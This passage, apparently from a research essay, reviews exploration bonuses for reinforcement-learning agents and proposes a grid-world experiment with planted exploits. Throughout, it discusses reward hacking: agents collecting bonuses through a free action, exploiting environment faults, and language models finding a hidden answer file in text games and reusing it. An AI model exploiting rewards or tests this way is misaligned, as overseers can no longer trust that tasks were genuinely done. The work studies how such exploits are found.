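Human-like expectations helped one model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Without any training in these worlds, it worked out from the layout of Boat Race that it should go round the track, and its hidden score was close to the maximum. A related model without extended reasoning did much worse, even after the researchers told it to complete laps.

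In two other worlds, the outcome depended on how the model interpreted a symbol. One contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent doesn't try to avoid being interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it. In the other world, most of the trained models mistook water for the goal, probably because reaching either one ends the episode. Drowning quickly was also penalised less than wandering, so training reinforced the mistake.

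## Ways to keep unnamed states in view, and an experiment that would decide

Designers have several ways to make an agent notice what captions leave out. The most developed adds a reward that doesn't depend on words or on anyone's idea of what is interesting.

### SENSEI: go to what looks interesting, then try what is uncertain

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, start from a chicken-and-egg problem: an agent can't know that something is interesting until it has tried it. Their solution adapts Motif to images:

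1. An agent explores without a task, using an existing method called Plan2Explore, and saves images of what it sees.
2. GPT-4 looks at pairs of these images and picks the more interesting one.
3. A small network learns to score images so that the scores reproduce GPT-4's choices.
4. A new agent learns a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the interest score of situations the agent hasn't reached yet.
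5. Eight more networks each predict the world model's next internal state. The agent earns a second reward for the disagreement (the variance) between their predictions, which is high where the agent has had little relevant experience.

At each step, the agent's reward is

reward = α × interest + β × disagreement

The weights change when the interest score passes a threshold. The experiments used two MiniHack tasks and Robodesk. In the MiniHack tasks, the agent needs a key to open a door or a chest. Robodesk simulates a robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks and a drawer.

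| | Robodesk | Key and door | Key and chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of situations below the threshold | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Weights below it (interest, disagreement) | 1, 0 | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0.05 |
| Weights above it (interest, disagreement) | 0.1, 1 | 0.3, 1 | 0.25, 1 |

The agent therefore heads for something interesting, such as the key, and once there it tries whatever it can't yet predict.

None of the agents received task reward while exploring. SENSEI's agents completed the MiniHack tasks more often than Plan2Explore's, which seek only disagreement, in ten runs of 500,000 steps on each task. They also handled most objects more often in three runs of a million steps on Robodesk. There, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the robot arm, and random network distillation mostly moved it around the middle of the desk, hitting buttons.

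The researchers then used SENSEI's world model to learn the key-and-door task. This took between a tenth and a hundredth as many steps as PPO, which needed more than 20 million. Part of that gap comes from using any world model, since PPO has none.

Without the disagreement reward, agents in the chest task often carried the key to the chest and then hovered beside it. Standing there with the key counted as interesting, and opening the chest ended the episode, so they had no reason to open it.

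The cost is moderate. At the prices Sancaktar and colleagues quote, GPT-4's judgements cost about $200 for each MiniHack task and about $1,200 for Robodesk, where GPT-4 judged every pair from two camera angles. Training is about a quarter slower than with Plan2Explore.

### Whether the disagreement reward would reach a merged state

Disagreement depends on the world model's internal state, not on a caption, so two states with the same caption can earn different rewards. The reward also depends on what is nearby. Suppose an odd state has a disagreement of 0.9. If it is next to something with an interest score of 0.8, above the threshold, the Robodesk weights give a reward of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 = 0.98. If it is in a bare corridor with an interest score of 0.2, the reward is 0.2, the same as for any other part of the corridor. The key-and-door weights would raise it to 0.29.

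SENSEI should therefore help an agent discover that a ramp passes through a wall when pushed at an odd angle, because handling objects tends to count as interesting. It would be much less help in finding a gap in the wall of an empty corridor.

Such a gap poses another problem if it looks like solid wall. Eight networks trained only on solid walls will probably all predict that this one is solid too. Because they agree, the agent earns no extra reward for testing it. Once the agent gets through by chance, the predictions may start to differ, which would reward it for returning. SENSEI is therefore probably better at keeping an agent near an oddity than at finding one that looks ordinary, though nobody has tested this.

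The world model also has a memory, so disagreement could reflect the order in which the agent lit two lamps, but the interest score can't, because GPT-4 compared still images. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest using videos instead. They also found that SENSEI partly reinforces the habits of the agent that collected the first images. When that agent mostly stretched its arm, the next one concentrated on the cabinet and the block that a stretched arm tends to hit.

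### Adding state novelty to caption novelty

L-NovelD's sum of two bonuses is simpler, and Mu and colleagues found that it performed worse without the state bonus. They also tried feeding the state and the caption into a single novelty network. This worked well in MiniGrid but less well in MiniHack, where direct control over the balance between the two bonuses helped.

That balance is hard to set. When Sancaktar and colleagues replaced SENSEI's switching weights with fixed ones, none of the six combinations they tried consistently did as well. With more weight on interest, the robot handled little besides the drawer, the buttons and one block.

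Designers usually choose the weight that gives the best results on the task, but this can't reveal exploits that are absent during tuning. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, shows that this approach can fail badly. Metoyer used 1,560 training runs to search for the best bonus built from four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something (a toggle). The best bonus rewarded the first pickup, drop and toggle of each episode and rewarded new views repeatedly, so it resembled a mixture of state novelty and caption novelty with a three-word vocabulary.

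This bonus helped on a task that Metoyer had kept out of the search. Metoyer then added an action that let the agent collect whatever bonus was left without earning it. On a locked-door task, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The lesson for tuning is the same, even though the flaw was in the bonus rather than the task reward.

### Captions that leave less out

People and models will mention negation, time and position when asked, but Kamath and colleagues found that each request works only for the information it specifies. Instructions that asked for counts and positions produced at most one statement about time in 100 captions. Training on better captions also helps. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on data in which 39% of the examples involved counting, its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of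 ordinary data.

More detail also weakens the reason for using captions. Suppose a captioner has 100 captions and starts to include one of 20 coin counts, the on/off settings of three switches and one of four directions. Each caption can then become 20 × 8 × 4 = 640 captions, or 64,000 in total, and the agent can spend its time collecting new combinations of these details. Mu and colleagues removed numbers from the MiniHack messages to avoid this kind of growth.

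A designer could instead count each detail separately, which needs only 100 + 20 + 8 + 4 = 132 counters. But then a state with a familiar coin count and a familiar switch setting gets only a small bonus, even if the agent has never seen the two together and their combination matters.

### New words for behaviour that has none

Some behaviour may go unmentioned because there is no word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that new words would help them communicate. Their example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which may reflect a general idea that human players have no name for.

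The researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, using prompts that contain the word, answers that fit the intended meaning and answers that don't. In one test that resembles an exploration problem, a Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, whereas ten random guesses have a 69% chance. A new word trained on requests for a different answer made the model's guesses much more varied.

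In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The model could often explain the word, and replacing the word with the model's explanation closed 83% of the gap.

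The model also suggested a stranger synonym, "lack", for a word that meant "in a single sentence". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's replies from about 43 sentences to 16, and it worked on a Gemini model too. If captioners also use ordinary words in senses that people don't share, a designer could misread a log of captions.

New words are hard to use for exploration for two reasons. First, the model can read a new word but can't write it, so a captioner couldn't put it in a caption. A designer might get around this by asking the model at each step whether the word applies, but both studies used only text, and nobody has tried this with an agent. Second, the method needs 2,100 examples for each of the seven concepts, so somebody has to find a behaviour before naming it. New words would therefore work best after another method, such as state novelty or disagreement, has found something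 odd. A new word could then separate it from the familiar states around it.

### Seeing more also means reaching more

All of these remedies give the agent a reason to visit unnamed exploits as well as unnamed solutions. Disagreement is high around a wall that is only sometimes solid. If a captioner outputs a new caption saying that a robot is passing through a wall, the agent earns the full bonus. Once an exploit has a name, L-AMIGo's teacher can set it as a goal.

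A designer can partly avoid this by using two captioners, a coarse one for the bonus and a detailed one for a log. The detailed captions show the designer what happened without rewarding the agent for it. They are also more reliable as a record, because training never uses them. But a log covers only what the agent has done, so it can't reveal a flaw that the agent hasn't reached.

To find flaws in advance, the designer can train an agent with every available bonus in a copy of the environment, fix the flaws it finds, and discard it before training the real agent. This requires an extra training run, but the search for flaws no longer teaches the final agent to exploit them. Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits of a badly chosen reward, which call for a new reward, from exploits of bugs in the environment, which call for fixing the bugs.

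### The closest experiments so far

No published study appears to have compared how soon agents find exploits with and without captions under different novelty bonuses. Several studies are similar enough to help with designing the experiment.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) planted an exploit in MiniGrid, using an earlier, hand-designed bonus of the same type. Agents solved a locked-door task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they had an action that collected the bonus for free. An episode that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total, and on all 200 maps Metoyer checked, some route that solved the task earned more. The best policy would still solve the task, using the free action once or twice per episode for a slight gain. The agents' actions stayed close to random, so they hadn't become skilled at the exploit either. An experiment on exploits therefore needs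 a category for runs in which the agent learns nothing.

Metoyer also reports that the program that detected events missed doors opening in the first episode of each parallel copy of the game. In every episode, it missed pickups and door changes on the last step. A similar fault could ruin an experiment on captions, because an exploit that ends the episode would lose its final caption.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games for language models, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and automatically detected when models used them. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row, they often needed several games to find the exploit, but once they had found it, they almost always used it again. This is another reason to measure discovery separately from repetition. The study involved no training or novelty bonus.

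Malegaonkar and colleagues show why such an experiment needs many runs. They recorded when each run first reached the goal and found what they call a "seed lottery", in which some runs of the same agent learn the task and others never do.

### A proposed experiment with two planted exploits

The following design is an original proposal. It uses one small grid world in which two exploits differ only in their captions.

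The world has two rooms with a locked door between them. To get a reward of 1, the agent must find a key, open the door and pick up a ball at the far end of the second room. The second room also has two wall panels at equal distances from the door, each with a hidden fault. If the agent takes four particular actions in a row in front of a panel, the environment wrongly reports success and gives a reward of 1.2. Each correct action changes the panel's colour, and a wrong one resets it. With seven actions to choose from, a random sequence of four succeeds 1 time in 2,401.

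After each correct action, one panel produces a new caption, such as "the panel turns red". Correct actions at the other panel produce the same caption as an ordinary step. Half of the runs swap the captions between the panels, so neither a panel's position nor its action sequence can explain the result. The agent never sees the captions, because Mu and colleagues found that reading them helps by itself. The map stays fixed, which lets the bonuses use lifetime counts.

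| Bonus | Formula |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| State novelty | 1/√N(s) |
| Caption novelty | 1/√N(L(s)) |
| Shuffled captions | 1/√N(L′(s)), where L′ assigns the same captions to random states, each about as often as before |
| Both novelties | ½ × 1/√N(s) + ½ × 1/√N(L(s)) |

The shuffled captions serve the same purpose as in Tam and colleagues' control. The weight β should be set so that an agent acting at random receives the same average reward from every bonus.

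An agent that has learned one exploit may stop exploring and never find the other. The experiment therefore needs two versions, one in which the faults pay and one in which the environment records them but pays nothing. Three measurements matter:

- **Episodes to first discovery** of each fault. A run that never finds a fault ranks behind all those that do.
- **Visits to the second room before discovery.** This separates getting through the door from noticing the fault.
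- **How each run ends** in the paid version: with the ball, the captioned exploit, the uncaptioned exploit or none of them.

Each bonus needs at least 30 runs for each version. If 2 out of 5 runs end in an exploit, the 95% interval for the true share is 5% to 85%. With 12 out of 30, it narrows to 23–59%. Even with 30 runs, a true difference between 40% and 75% would be statistically significant only about three times in four. Five bonuses and two versions make 300 runs, far fewer than Metoyer used to search for a bonus.

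### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Captions keep agents away from unnamed exploits | With caption novelty, agents need more visits to find the uncaptioned fault than with no bonus | They need no more visits |
| Captions mainly make agents better explorers | With caption novelty, agents find the uncaptioned fault in fewer episodes than with no bonus | They need as many episodes, or more |
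| Only the coarseness of captions matters | Shuffled captions give about the same results as true ones | Results differ clearly |
| State novelty makes up for missing captions | With both novelties, agents find the uncaptioned fault about as soon as with state novelty alone | They find it much later |

Agents with no bonus, or with a state-novelty bonus, should find the two faults equally often. If they don't, something other than the captions differs between the panels, and the researchers need to correct it before interpreting the other results.

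The comparison with no bonus matters because rewarding caption novelty could make the uncaptioned fault neither easier nor harder to find. In that case, most runs with the bonus might still end in the captioned exploit because the agent found it first. If that exploit were removed, the agent would be as likely to find the uncaptioned fault as an agent with no bonus that visits the room equally often.

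The first two views in the table could also both be right, if caption novelty gets the agent through the door much more often but makes it less likely to find the uncaptioned fault on each visit. A designer who looked only at behaviour inside the second room would then conclude that captions make the agent safer, but would conclude the opposite from the total number of episodes in which the agent finds the fault.

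If the captions make a difference, the next step would be to replace the written messages with a vision-language model's captions and add SENSEI's disagreement reward as a sixth bonus. The panels would test the weakness that the corridor example suggests, because they look like ordinary wall until the agent takes the first correct action.
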